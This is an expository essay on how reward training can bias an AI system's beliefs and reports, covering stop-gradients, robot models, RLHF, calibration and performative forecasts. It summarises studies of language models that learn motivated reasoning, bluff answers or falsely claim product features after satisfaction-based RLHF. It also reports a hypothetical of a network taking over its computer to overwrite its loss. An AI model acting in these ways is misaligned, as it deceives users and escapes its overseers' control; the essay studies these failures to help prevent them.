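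An agent can explore without biasing its world model. Curiosity-driven methods, which Liu and colleagues review, give the policy extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states or reducing the agent's uncertainty. For general models, these methods lack the regret guarantees of reward-biased estimation. But a designer can use the extra reward to train only the policy and critic, with a stop-gradient blocking its gradients from the world model. The agent would then try the untested door because it is untested, while its world model's estimate of the chance that the door is open would remain unbiased.

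## Robot policies and language models that keep knowledge and behaviour in the same weights

A stop-gradient can fully protect a world model only if the model has its own parameters, or weights. In many agents, the same weights store knowledge of the world and determine actions. A designer can still block some gradients, but any objective that trains the shared weights can change knowledge and behaviour together.

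### Policies and critics that share an encoder

The simplest agent of this kind has an encoder that feeds both a policy and a critic, and no dynamics model. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, trained such agents to control simulated bodies. With reward as the only training signal, an agent that learned from images scored 33 out of 1,000 on a walking task, compared with 974 for one that received exact joint positions and speeds. The researchers added an image-reconstruction loss to give the encoder more to learn from. Training became unstable when the policy and critic losses also changed the encoder. The two causes were randomness in the encoder's output and the policy's gradient. Blocking that gradient at the encoder improved results considerably.

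A policy gradient that changes the encoder could bias the latent state, as in the lion example. Yarats and colleagues emphasise a different problem: every policy update also changed the critic the policy was learning from. They measured scores, so their experiment doesn't show whether the encoder began to represent situations as better than they were.

The final design trained the shared part of the encoder only on image reconstruction and the critic's prediction error. The resulting agent matched the best world-model agents of the time on six tasks. A linear formula could recover a simulated robot's joint positions and speeds much more accurately from this agent's latent state than from that of an agent trained without reconstruction.

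*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate encoders for the policy and critic on 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The separate encoders specialised, and with one standard algorithm, consecutive latent states shared 324 per cent more information in the critic's encoder than in a shared encoder, and 96 per cent less in the policy's encoder.

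In one example, a robot inspects parts on an assembly line. The policy's choice of action depends only on whether the current part is defective. The critic's estimate of future reward also depends on how many parts are left. In an agent without a world model, knowledge of how events unfold is therefore more likely to be in the critic's encoder. Separate encoders also performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity doesn't explain the benefit.

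Garcin and colleagues found that the critic influenced what the policy's encoder represented even when the two had separate encoders. They traced this to the data, because the critic's estimates affect which actions the policy learns and therefore what the agent observes. When they added a training objective to the critic alone, the information in those observations changed, but the policy's encoder extracted about the same share of it as before.

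*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that sharing weights between the policy and the critic saves computation and can improve the representation. It also warns that if the policy's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

### Knowledge insulation in robot models

Robot designers face a similar choice when they start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the internet. Such a model can recognise a spoon and understand an instruction to pick it up, but it can't control a motor. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence studied how to add motor control without damaging what the model already knows.

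Its earlier robot model, π0, attaches a smaller network called an action expert to the vision-language model, or backbone. The action expert turns the backbone's internal representations into smooth movements. The action expert's weights start out random, so its first gradients carry little useful information about how to change the backbone.

Suppose the backbone correctly represents a spoon as z = 1, and the correct action is also 1. The action expert outputs v × z, with a random starting weight of v = −0.5. The squared error is (−0.5 − 1)² = 2.25, and its slope with respect to z is 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers z to 0.85, even though the error came entirely from v. A stop-gradient on z would keep it at 1 while v learned.

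In the real model, the stop-gradient sits inside the attention layers, the only place where the two networks interact. Each action token compares its query, a list of numbers, with the backbone tokens' keys to determine how much to take from each. It then adds up the backbone tokens' values in those proportions. Driess and colleagues put stop-gradients around both the keys and the values:

```
scores = query(action) × sg(key(backbone))
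result = weights(scores) × sg(value(backbone)) + contribution from other action tokens
```

The action expert can still use everything the backbone represents, but the expert's errors can't change the backbone. An attention mask also stops information flowing from the action expert to the backbone.

The backbone still has to learn about robots, because its original training included no robot data. Driess and colleagues also train it to predict the recorded actions as discrete tokens, much as it predicts words. This helps it learn to represent whatever matters for movement. They mix in image captioning, questions about images and robot planning to preserve its general knowledge. At run time, the robot uses the action expert, which is faster than generating action tokens one by one.

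| Design | What trains the backbone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | the action expert's errors | often ignores instructions, and needs 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to perform similarly at clearing a table |
| Frozen backbone | nothing | scores 0 per cent |
| Joint training without a stop-gradient | action tokens, image and text data, the action expert's errors | follows instructions well when clearing a table, but poorly when putting items in a drawer |
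| Knowledge insulation | action tokens, image and text data | performs best on the real-robot tasks |

In one test, a person told a robot controlled by π0 to put a spoon in a bin, but it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Freezing the backbone failed, but it worked for Dreamer 4, whose frozen transformer had already learned from recordings of the game it was going to play.

Adding image and text data also improved instruction-following, even without the stop-gradient, and was particularly important for handling unfamiliar objects. On DROID, a public benchmark of tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09, so the difference could be chance. The insulated model still ignored some instructions, probably because the training recordings often made the instruction predictable from the image.

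These experiments use imitation learning, with no reward. Both action losses measure how well the model reproduces recorded movements, so the results show interference between objectives, not wishful thinking. In the spoon example, the direction of the damage depends on the random starting weight v. If v had started at 0.5 instead of −0.5, z would have risen to 1.05.

### When one set of probabilities is both forecast and policy

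A language model's beliefs are harder to protect from reward. The model is first trained to predict the next word of existing text, usually with the log loss, so its probabilities are forecasts. Reinforcement learning then uses the same probabilities as a policy and makes responses that earn reward more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects people's judgements of a model's responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the trained model as an exponential tilt of the original toward responses that people find more acceptable. The reward bonus that moved the belief about the door from 0.5 to 0.731, with k = 1, has the same exponential form. If people reward the answer "open", the tilt makes a language model more likely to give that answer.

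An answer of 0.731 earns more approval than 0.5, but it is a wrong forecast about the door. We can't tell from the number alone whether the model's belief has changed or only its answer, because the network might still represent the chance as 0.5 internally. The paper contrasts RLHF with a system that keeps the original model fixed and selects among its responses, which would leave its forecasts intact.

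### Reasoning toward a rewarded conclusion

Models that reason in writing before they answer can also learn to argue for whatever training rewarded. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They trained it separately for each of five behaviours: complying with harmful requests, choosing risky options, choosing safe ones, taking a smaller reward now, and waiting for a larger one.

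For each training question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with its reasoning. Howe and Carroll used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as good and bad examples, and repeated this for ten rounds. On the four choice tasks, the score depended on the recommendation and format, not the quality of the reasoning. They then tested the model by giving it new questions and a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

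Over the ten rounds, the models increasingly disregarded the principles and misinterpreted them to justify doing so. One model, trained to choose safe options, still chose a guaranteed modest outcome over a chance of treasure when instructed to maximise the potential payoff. Its stated reason was that the certainty was itself "the highest potential reward".

Another language model rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Across all five behaviours, the average moved from mostly genuine to highly motivated. For the model trained to be safe and told to take risks, the rater judged only 45 per cent of first-round responses and 35 per cent of second-round responses to be mostly genuine or better. The rater was probably too harsh, since almost 60 per cent of the first-round responses still followed the principles.

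The test prompt for the choice tasks also encouraged motivated reasoning, because it asked the model what it wanted to do and then how the principles supported that choice. A stricter prompt without the first question produced less motivated reasoning, but the increase during training was still meaningful.

Reversing the reward also reversed the models' arguments: the model trained to take risks downplayed danger when told to be safe, while the one trained to be safe downplayed the value of a gamble. By the sign-reversal test for value-aware losses, this distortion follows what training rewarded and isn't just poor reasoning. But the evidence is limited to what the models wrote, and a model can write that a certain outcome has the highest potential payoff without representing it that way internally.

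### Changed beliefs and changed statements

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's statements and its beliefs separately. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The study tested shopping assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out, or didn't mention it.

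| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's belief by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability it gave to the answer that the feature was present. They then calculated 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the assistant's claims. A score near 0 means claims depend closely on beliefs, and a score near 1 means they are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the score by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it became confused about it.

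But the score can't rule out a change in beliefs. If a model's beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and it claims that the first two have it, the score is about 0.01. If it starts claiming that the third has it too, the score rises to about 0.34. If training also raised every belief by 0.1, the score would still be about 0.34, because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation. The multiple-choice answers also come from the weights that RLHF changed, so they aren't an independent record of what the model believes.

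Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, looked inside the network instead. They trained a language model on logic puzzles that give facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. They rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a proof, but rewarded "underivable" only when the model also gave a correct list of everything that does follow. On underivable puzzles, the model initially produced a correct list in 77 per cent of its attempts, so with a reward of 0.5 for bluffing "derivable" and 0.52 for a correct list, an honest attempt received only 0.40 on average. In runs with this ratio of rewards, the share of honest answers on underivable puzzles fell from 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent.

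Before the training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to distinguish derivable puzzles from underivable ones. They then applied the same probe to ten models that had learned to bluff. When given a random puzzle of each type, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92 to 99 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it.

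But the scores had also moved, so with its original cutoff the probe now classified 55 to 98 per cent of underivable puzzles as derivable. A shift in belief could have the same effect. If beliefs of 0.2 and 0.6 rise to 0.7 and 0.9, their order stays the same, but the lower one is now wrongly above one-half.

The shift in the probe's scores may also reflect the answer the model was about to give rather than its belief. The probe was fitted to a model that answered underivable puzzles honestly 99 per cent of the time, so the truth and the intended answer nearly always matched. Testing this possibility would require fitting a probe to cases where the two differ. The experiment tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters, on artificial puzzles.

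Bottman and Oblomkov found that rewards can also push answers the other way. They trained two models to find bugs in computer programs, rewarding them either for demonstrating a bug or for answering "correct", an answer they did not check. When the expected reward for trying to demonstrate a bug was three times the reward for answering "correct", the trained models labelled about half of the correct programs as buggy. The paper reports no probe of these models, so it is unclear whether their internal assessments also changed.

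### Confidence after reinforcement learning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not encourage calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this kind of training steadily raised the confidence of an 8-billion-parameter model and increased one measure of its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

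Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the model to state its confidence q and added the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, to the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² grows with p, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

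The log loss doesn't work here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even with the correct confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

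Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from several paragraphs of text, with the relevant paragraphs missing for some questions. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error |
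|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone reduced the calibration error on similar questions, apparently because the model got more answers right rather than because it became more cautious. Its calibration errors were 0.37 on similar questions and 0.46 on the others, matching the 37 and 46 per cent of answers it got wrong. This would happen if it claimed nearly complete confidence in every answer.

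On similar questions, the same model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The average probability the model gave to the words of its answer did better, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one 72 per cent of the time. But this average was still far too high overall, so neither measure could be read as the probability that an answer was correct.

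The calibration reward produces a reward-maximisation gradient, the kind that Dreamer keeps out of its world model. This gradient is safer here because the reward for stating a confidence is highest when that confidence is accurate. In the lion example, by contrast, lowering the belief benefited the policy side whether or not a lion was there.

Other recent methods pursue the same goal. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a three-level reward that distinguishes uncertainty from a wrong answer, and reports fewer false answers than the methods it was compared with. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) trains a model on the gap between the result it predicts for its own attempt and the verified result, and improves both performance and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing calibration methods reduced accuracy, whereas *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026)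 reports a method that matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training on two mathematical models. These methods address a model's confidence in its own answers, but a model that correctly estimates how often it makes mistakes can still have a biased view of the world.

### The missing measurement

No one has measured whether reward training shifts what a language model internally predicts about the world. Some evidence suggests the effect would be small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer but rarely lets it solve problems that the original model couldn't solve in many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. But a biased forecast would also look, from outside, like a change in how often the model gives an answer.

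A direct test could use a simulated door that is open half the time. Researchers would reward one copy of a model for telling users that the door is open, and another for telling them that it is shut. They would then ask both copies to continue a plain log of the door's past states, a task neither had been rewarded for, and to choose between the door and a corridor when the reward depends on what actually happens. If both copies still predicted "open" half the time in the log and took the corridor, training would have changed only what they told users. If their log predictions moved in opposite directions, the reward would have changed their forecasts as well.

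## The argument for keeping beliefs separate from goals

An agent uses its predictions to judge which of its actions were good, so if reward training shifts those predictions, it will also distort those judgments. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, makes this argument in two essays, *Partial Agency* (2019) and *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). Demski calls the central claims intuitive and conjectural, and some are much stronger than others.

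### Why learning to act depends on prediction

To learn, an agent needs updates, which are changes to its parameters that are more likely than not to be improvements. Demski argues that prediction gets its updates "for free". Suppose an agent gives the door a 0.5 chance of being open, goes there and finds it open. Its squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0.7 would have given an error of 0.09, and a forecast of 0.3 an error of 0.49. The agent can use this one observation to score every forecast it could have made, so it knows which way to adjust its forecast.

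Acting provides less information. An agent that takes the corridor and earns 0.6 doesn't observe the reward it would have received by choosing the door, so it can't determine whether 0.6 was a good result. It may also be unclear which action earned the reward. In Demski's example, the critical action comes at time 12 and the reward at time 32.

Demski concludes that the agent has to base updates to its actions on something it has learned by prediction. A world model can estimate the reward the door would have given. A critic can partly fill the same role, because an action was probably good if expected value rises after it. Researchers call an agent with a critic but no world model "model-free", but Demski points out that its critic still learns by predicting.

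If goals can change those predictions, they also change the signal that trains the policy. An agent that correctly believes the door is open half the time values it at 0.1 less than the corridor, so training moves its policy away from the door. The reward bonus of k = 1 raised that probability from 0.5 to 0.707, which makes the door seem worth 0.107 more than the corridor, so training moves the policy toward it. Demski therefore thinks we may have to use an "incorruptible" system for beliefs, which learns from observation, and a separate system that uses those beliefs to learn how to act.

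Demski's warning about corruption draws on classifier systems, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. These systems consisted of many small rules that paid one another for help. In an early version, a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. Parasitic rules then accumulated money by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves.

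### Learning to act without a model

A policy-gradient method makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, without predicting what other actions would have earned, so the claim that action can't supply its own updates is too strong. Suppose an agent chooses between the door and the corridor with equal probability, and its policy's only parameter is the log odds of taking the corridor. The update is +0.3 after a trip down the corridor, −0.5 after finding the door open, and 0 after finding it shut. The average is +0.025, which correctly favours the corridor. But single updates have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the agent needs about 170 trips before the average update is as large as its standard error.

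Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection in the discussion of the essay, and Demski accepted it as a plausible counterexample. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, as revised, adds that policy gradients are noisier and seem to require an environment where the agent keeps returning to the same situations. Evolution is another exception, since reproductive success scores each genome directly, but an animal can't use that score to learn during its own life.

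An agent can learn to act without a model, but one that learns from a model depends on the model's accuracy. DreamerV3 uses a policy-gradient method on imagined trips, so false predictions would still mislead its policy.

### Fitting beliefs to the world

When a belief and the world disagree, changing either one would remove the disagreement. If a model wrongly predicts that a door is shut, it could learn that the door is often open, or the agent could make the prediction true by locking the door. Demski observes that when we want the truth, we change only the belief. To satisfy a preference, we change the world instead.

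Demski compares this one-way fit to a stop-gradient. A predictor's parameters affect its loss through a legitimate channel, which is how well the predictions match the data, and an illegitimate one, which is how the predictions alter the data. Training that adjusts the parameters only through the legitimate channel behaves as though a stop-gradient blocked the other.

An agent can easily reduce its model's prediction loss illegitimately, by avoiding what is hard to predict instead of improving the model. Even a perfect model has an average log loss of 0.69 per visit to a door that is open half the time, while the corridor is fully predictable. If training adjusted the policy to reduce this loss, the policy would avoid the door, however much reward the agent got there.

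Demski argues that supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, fits beliefs to the world without special precautions. If a slightly worse answer to one question would make the next question much easier, the loss on the first question still pushes the network away from the worse answer. The lower loss on the second question strengthens whichever parts of the network answered it, which need not be the parts that made it easy. Parts that benefit from this manipulation without giving the worse answer therefore do better than parts that give it, and the manipulation tends to disappear. The manipulation can survive in reinforcement learning, because training credits earlier actions with later rewards.

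One reader suggested that this happens because supervised learning treats its examples as independent. Demski replied that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all computable hypotheses, doesn't assume independence and still wouldn't systematically learn to manipulate its data. The essay leaves open whether anyone can turn the argument into a proof.

### A forecast that can start a bank run

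When a forecast affects the event it describes, we can calculate each channel's effect. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

Suppose that announcing a chance of q makes the true chance

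f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

An honest forecast has to equal the chance that it brings about. This happens only at q = 0.5, the fixed point of f. The expected Brier loss is

(q − f)² + f(1 − f),

where the first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Announced chance | True chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
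| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest loss of any forecast. A forecaster that minimises its loss both by predicting the outcome and by influencing it will announce 0 or 1, although it knows the true chance will then be 0.2 or 0.8, respectively. The Brier score is proper, but that guarantees honesty only when the forecast can't influence the outcome.

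Other scores have the same fault to different degrees. With the log loss, the best forecasts in this example are about 0.165 and 0.835, which lead to true chances of 0.30 and 0.70. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022) proves that for every strictly proper score, there are situations where the only honest forecast doesn't have the best expected score. It also proves that, under mild conditions, if f is a smooth curve drawn at random, the best forecast is almost never honest unless it is exactly 0 or 1.

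The post explains the incentive by comparing forecasters to traders. A trader who already holds many contracts that pay out if an event happens can profit from buying another at a slight loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because the other contracts rise in value. The price at which that trader stops buying therefore no longer reveals what the trader believes.

Even a weak influence on the outcome can distort a forecast. If the true chance is 0.225 + 0.25q, where q is the forecast, the honest forecast is 0.3, but the forecast with the lowest Brier loss is 0.2, which makes the true chance 0.275. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 948 randomly generated relationships between forecast and truth. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. These toy models assumed linear influence, so they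 give only a rough idea of how large the errors might be elsewhere.

### Stopping the gradient through the world's response

Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study forecasters that treat the world's response as fixed while they adjust their forecasts. For the bank, the slope of the Brier loss is then

2(q − f) = 0.8(q − 0.5),

which is zero only at the honest forecast.

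At a forecast of 0.9, this slope is +0.32, so training lowers the forecast. Without the stop-gradient, the effect of the readers' response adds −0.48, which makes the total −0.16, and training raises the forecast toward 1. A forecaster with the stop-gradient could also announce the chance that its last forecast produced. Starting from 0.9, it would announce 0.74, then 0.644, then 0.586, and approach 0.5.

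Ordinary training applies this stop-gradient automatically. If the forecaster announces q and then observes y, which is 1 for a run and 0 for no run, backpropagation treats y as a fixed number and computes a slope of 2(q − y). Averaged over many occasions, the slope is 2(q − f). No gradient passes back through the bank's customers, because the computer has no differentiable model of them.

Other ways of training on the same score reopen the channel. Treutlein and Hudson point out that a policy-gradient method would try different forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, so it would learn to announce 0 or 1. Q-learning, which estimates the score of each possible forecast and picks the best, would do the same. A designer who used ordinary training might also get this result by comparing many versions of the training procedure and keeping the one with the lowest total loss.

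The calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used in reinforcement learning is therefore safer when a model's predictions can't affect the outcome. A language model's stated confidence can't change whether its answer to a factual question is right. But a public forecast of a bank run can help cause one, so the same reward could teach a model that makes such forecasts to cause bank runs.

An honest forecast can still be harmful. In the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the curve relating the forecast to the actual chance of a run has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecaster that repeatedly announces the chance its last forecast produced will settle at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it starts above. Both forecasts are honest, but at 0.9 a run is very likely. The stop-gradient prevents the forecaster from choosing between them to improve its score,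 so the starting forecast determines how likely a run becomes.

Designers could instead look for a better score. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper scores keep the best forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect the truth. But these scores penalise errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others, so a network trained on them might neglect whole ranges of forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can keep the best forecast this close to honest. Oesterheld and colleagues also reject adding a regularising penalty that makes the forecast less sensitive, because the score would no longer be proper. Forecasts would then be biased even when they had no influence, as the door forecasts were with a reward bonus.

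### Relevance, cost and the unified agent

Demski finds the two-part design unsatisfying. An agent can't model everything, so its goals ought to affect which things it models and how much computation it spends on them. A strict barrier would keep these practical concerns out of the system that forms beliefs. Demski would prefer a single learning process that handled them naturally, but doesn't know how to build one that resists corruption.

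Demski also doubts that the barrier would last in an agent able to redesign itself. Such an agent would have one part that maximises utility and another that maximises accuracy, and the utility-maximising part might remove the restriction on the other. If the agent needs accurate beliefs to act well, this would destroy the accuracy that made it effective.

One reader replied that a person can want accurate beliefs the way they want an accurate pocket calculator, which doesn't have to share its owner's goals. Demski largely agreed, and added that a belief system can correct for the goal system's influence if it has information about what the goal system is doing. In the door example, a belief system given the bonus of k = 1 could subtract kq(1 − q), or 0.207, from 0.707 and recover the true chance of 0.5. Ordinary gradient training doesn't make this correction, so the reply is less reassuring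 about today's networks.

### Beliefs that depend on utility

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected that the separation doesn't exist for agents with incomplete hypotheses. An incomplete hypothesis describes only part of the world, such as "the door is open at least 30 per cent of the time". Kosoy's agents plan for the worst case their hypotheses allow, so the rule they use to update their beliefs depends on their utility function.

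A standard puzzle about unknown odds shows how this can happen. A bag holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it isn't yellow. The agent must bet on red or blue, and a correct bet pays 1.

- Suppose a yellow ball would also have paid 1. Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue wins with 60 of the 90 balls, whatever the mix. A plan to bet on red might win with only 30, so the agent should plan to bet on blue.
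- Suppose a yellow ball would have paid nothing. A plan to bet on blue might never win, while a plan to bet on red wins with 30 balls, so the agent should plan to bet on red.

The agent gets the same evidence in both cases. To carry out the plan that was best beforehand, it has to consider what it would have earned from a yellow ball, even though it knows the ball isn't yellow. If it updated every possible mix and ignored that payoff, it would bet on red in both cases.

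Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed these ideas into infra-Bayesianism. In an introduction on the AI Alignment Forum, adamShimi describes it as groundwork for a theory of reinforcement learning when the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones.

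Kosoy's objection is sound against a rule that utility must never enter a belief update, but it doesn't support wishful thinking. Utility matters in the puzzle because the agent is guarding against bad possibilities, and the evidence rules out yellow whatever the agent wants.

### Networks that acquire goals of their own

Wei Dai, in the discussion of *Partial Agency*, questioned whether supervised learning produces one-way fit. Training might produce a network that has a goal, such as minimizing the loss value stored in the computer's memory. The network would answer most questions well, because good answers usually lower the loss. But if it became capable enough, it might output text that exploits a software flaw to take over the computer and overwrite the loss or the correct answer.

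Another participant thought such a goal unlikely, because it requires a detailed understanding of the computer and training tends to find simpler goals. Dai answered that a network with a simpler goal wouldn't do as well on sufficiently varied data. A third participant suggested that the goal could shift after training. A network that aims for accurate answers might detect that accurate answers always match the contents of a certain memory location, and start aiming for those contents instead.

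Demski accepted Dai's point that training which ignores effects on later questions doesn't guarantee one-way fit. A stop-gradient only controls how training changes a network. A network that has learned to plan could still try to change the world to suit its predictions. Nobody in the exchange offered an experiment, so the likelihood of such a network remains unknown.

### Which premises would forbid reweighting

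Demski's argument combines claims of different strength. All of them count against reward maximisation, but only the strictest also rules out reweighting.

| Premise | Reward maximisation | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Observation shows which way a prediction should move | blocked, because the bonus moves predictions without evidence | allowed, because a positive weight changes only the size of the step |
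| Learning to act relies on an accurate model | blocked, because it can reverse the policy's training | allowed, and useful if the model is too small to predict everything |
| Beliefs should fit the world | blocked, because the belief moves toward what is desirable | allowed, if the weight doesn't depend on the outcome |
| Goals must not influence beliefs at all | blocked | forbidden |

Predicting reward accurately also passes the first three tests, because a received reward is an observation like any other.

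An agent that chooses where to go can't fully satisfy the last premise, because its goals still influence which facts it learns. But the concern behind the premise is reasonable when the agent can set the weights, because a policy that learned to choose them after seeing the outcome could produce any belief it was rewarded for. A designer can prevent this by fixing a weighting rule in advance that does not depend on the outcome and keeps every weight above zero.

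## Wishful thinking in brains and in brain-like AGI designs

People choose what to read, whom to ask and which thoughts to pursue, often after guessing what they will find. These choices determine the evidence behind their beliefs. Their beliefs can therefore drift toward what they want to be true, even if the brain updates its predictions only from observation. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, makes this argument in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) and *Valence & Beliefs* (2023).

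Byrnes expects the same weakness in brain-like AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Byrnes calls it "brain-like" if it learns and makes decisions on principles similar to the brain's, even if it doesn't copy the brain neuron by neuron. Language models don't fit this description. Brains store beliefs and desires in different places and update them in different ways, which Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) calls a huge difference between brains and language models.

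### Predictions, valence and innate reward

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's model as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem learns from experience during the animal's life. A mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets the goals and reward signals that shape this learning.

The learning subsystem contains a world model, which predicts the next sensory input and learns from its errors, and a learned evaluation of thoughts, which resembles a critic. A thought can be a plan, a memory or an idea about the world. When one comes to mind, the evaluation predicts its consequences. Innate circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus combine those predictions with signals such as hunger and pain to produce the thought's valence, a number for how good or bad it seems. The brain keeps high-valence thoughts and may act on them, but drops low-valence ones and tries others.

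Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes how evaluations change with learning. Suppose a person values a plan at 10, but the reward turns out to be −5. Learning then lowers the value of whatever the person was thinking about. The world model changes only if the outcome differed from its prediction, whether or not the outcome was pleasant.

Reward in this model depends partly on what the agent believes, unlike the reward a Dreamer agent receives from a game. If a person who is short of salt thinks of eating a salty cracker, the innate circuits can reward the thought itself, before the person has tasted anything. Much of this anatomy is Byrnes's hypothesis, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus on it.

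*Reward Is Not Enough* argues, much as Alexander did with his lion example, that a single reward signal shouldn't train the whole brain. In Byrnes's version, a camper frightened by a huge spider would become worse at recognising spiders. Real brains seem to avoid this in several ways. Low-level sensory areas learn only by prediction. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate reward, learn little or nothing, because otherwise they could learn to produce more reward. The amygdala and some other areas have their own training signals.

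Two parts of one brain can need opposite rewards. When a young bird practises its song, the areas that control its voice should get more reward the better the song sounds, but the areas that decide whether to practise or look for food should get more reward for practising the worse the song sounds. Byrnes cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that birds use separate signals for the two.

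### How a choice of thoughts becomes a false belief

A person who opens an empty wallet believes it is empty, however much they want to find cash. Byrnes attributes this to the world model being trained on sensory input rather than reward. But valence still controls where people look and what they think about. Someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent can't just decide to believe it, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top fifty, and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Ordinary learning from those stories then produces a sincere belief.

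The same can happen with a door that is open half the time. Suppose an agent learns about the door from written reports with the result in the headline. The agent likes open doors, so it reads every report headed "open" but skips half of those headed "shut", which means it reads two "open" reports for every "shut" one. Its world model learns a 0.67 probability that the door is open, and the agent takes the door instead of the corridor that gives a reward of 0.6. A stop-gradient would not help, because no reward gradient has changed the model's parameters. The same is true when an agent replays its successful trips more often.

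An agent can also bias its beliefs by choosing when to stop reading. Suppose it reads up to three reports without seeing the headlines, estimates the chance that the door is open from the share of reports in which it was open, and stops as soon as this share exceeds 0.6. Half the time, the door is open in the first report, and the agent stops with an estimate of 1. Averaged over all possible sequences, its final estimate is again 0.67, even though it believed every report it read.

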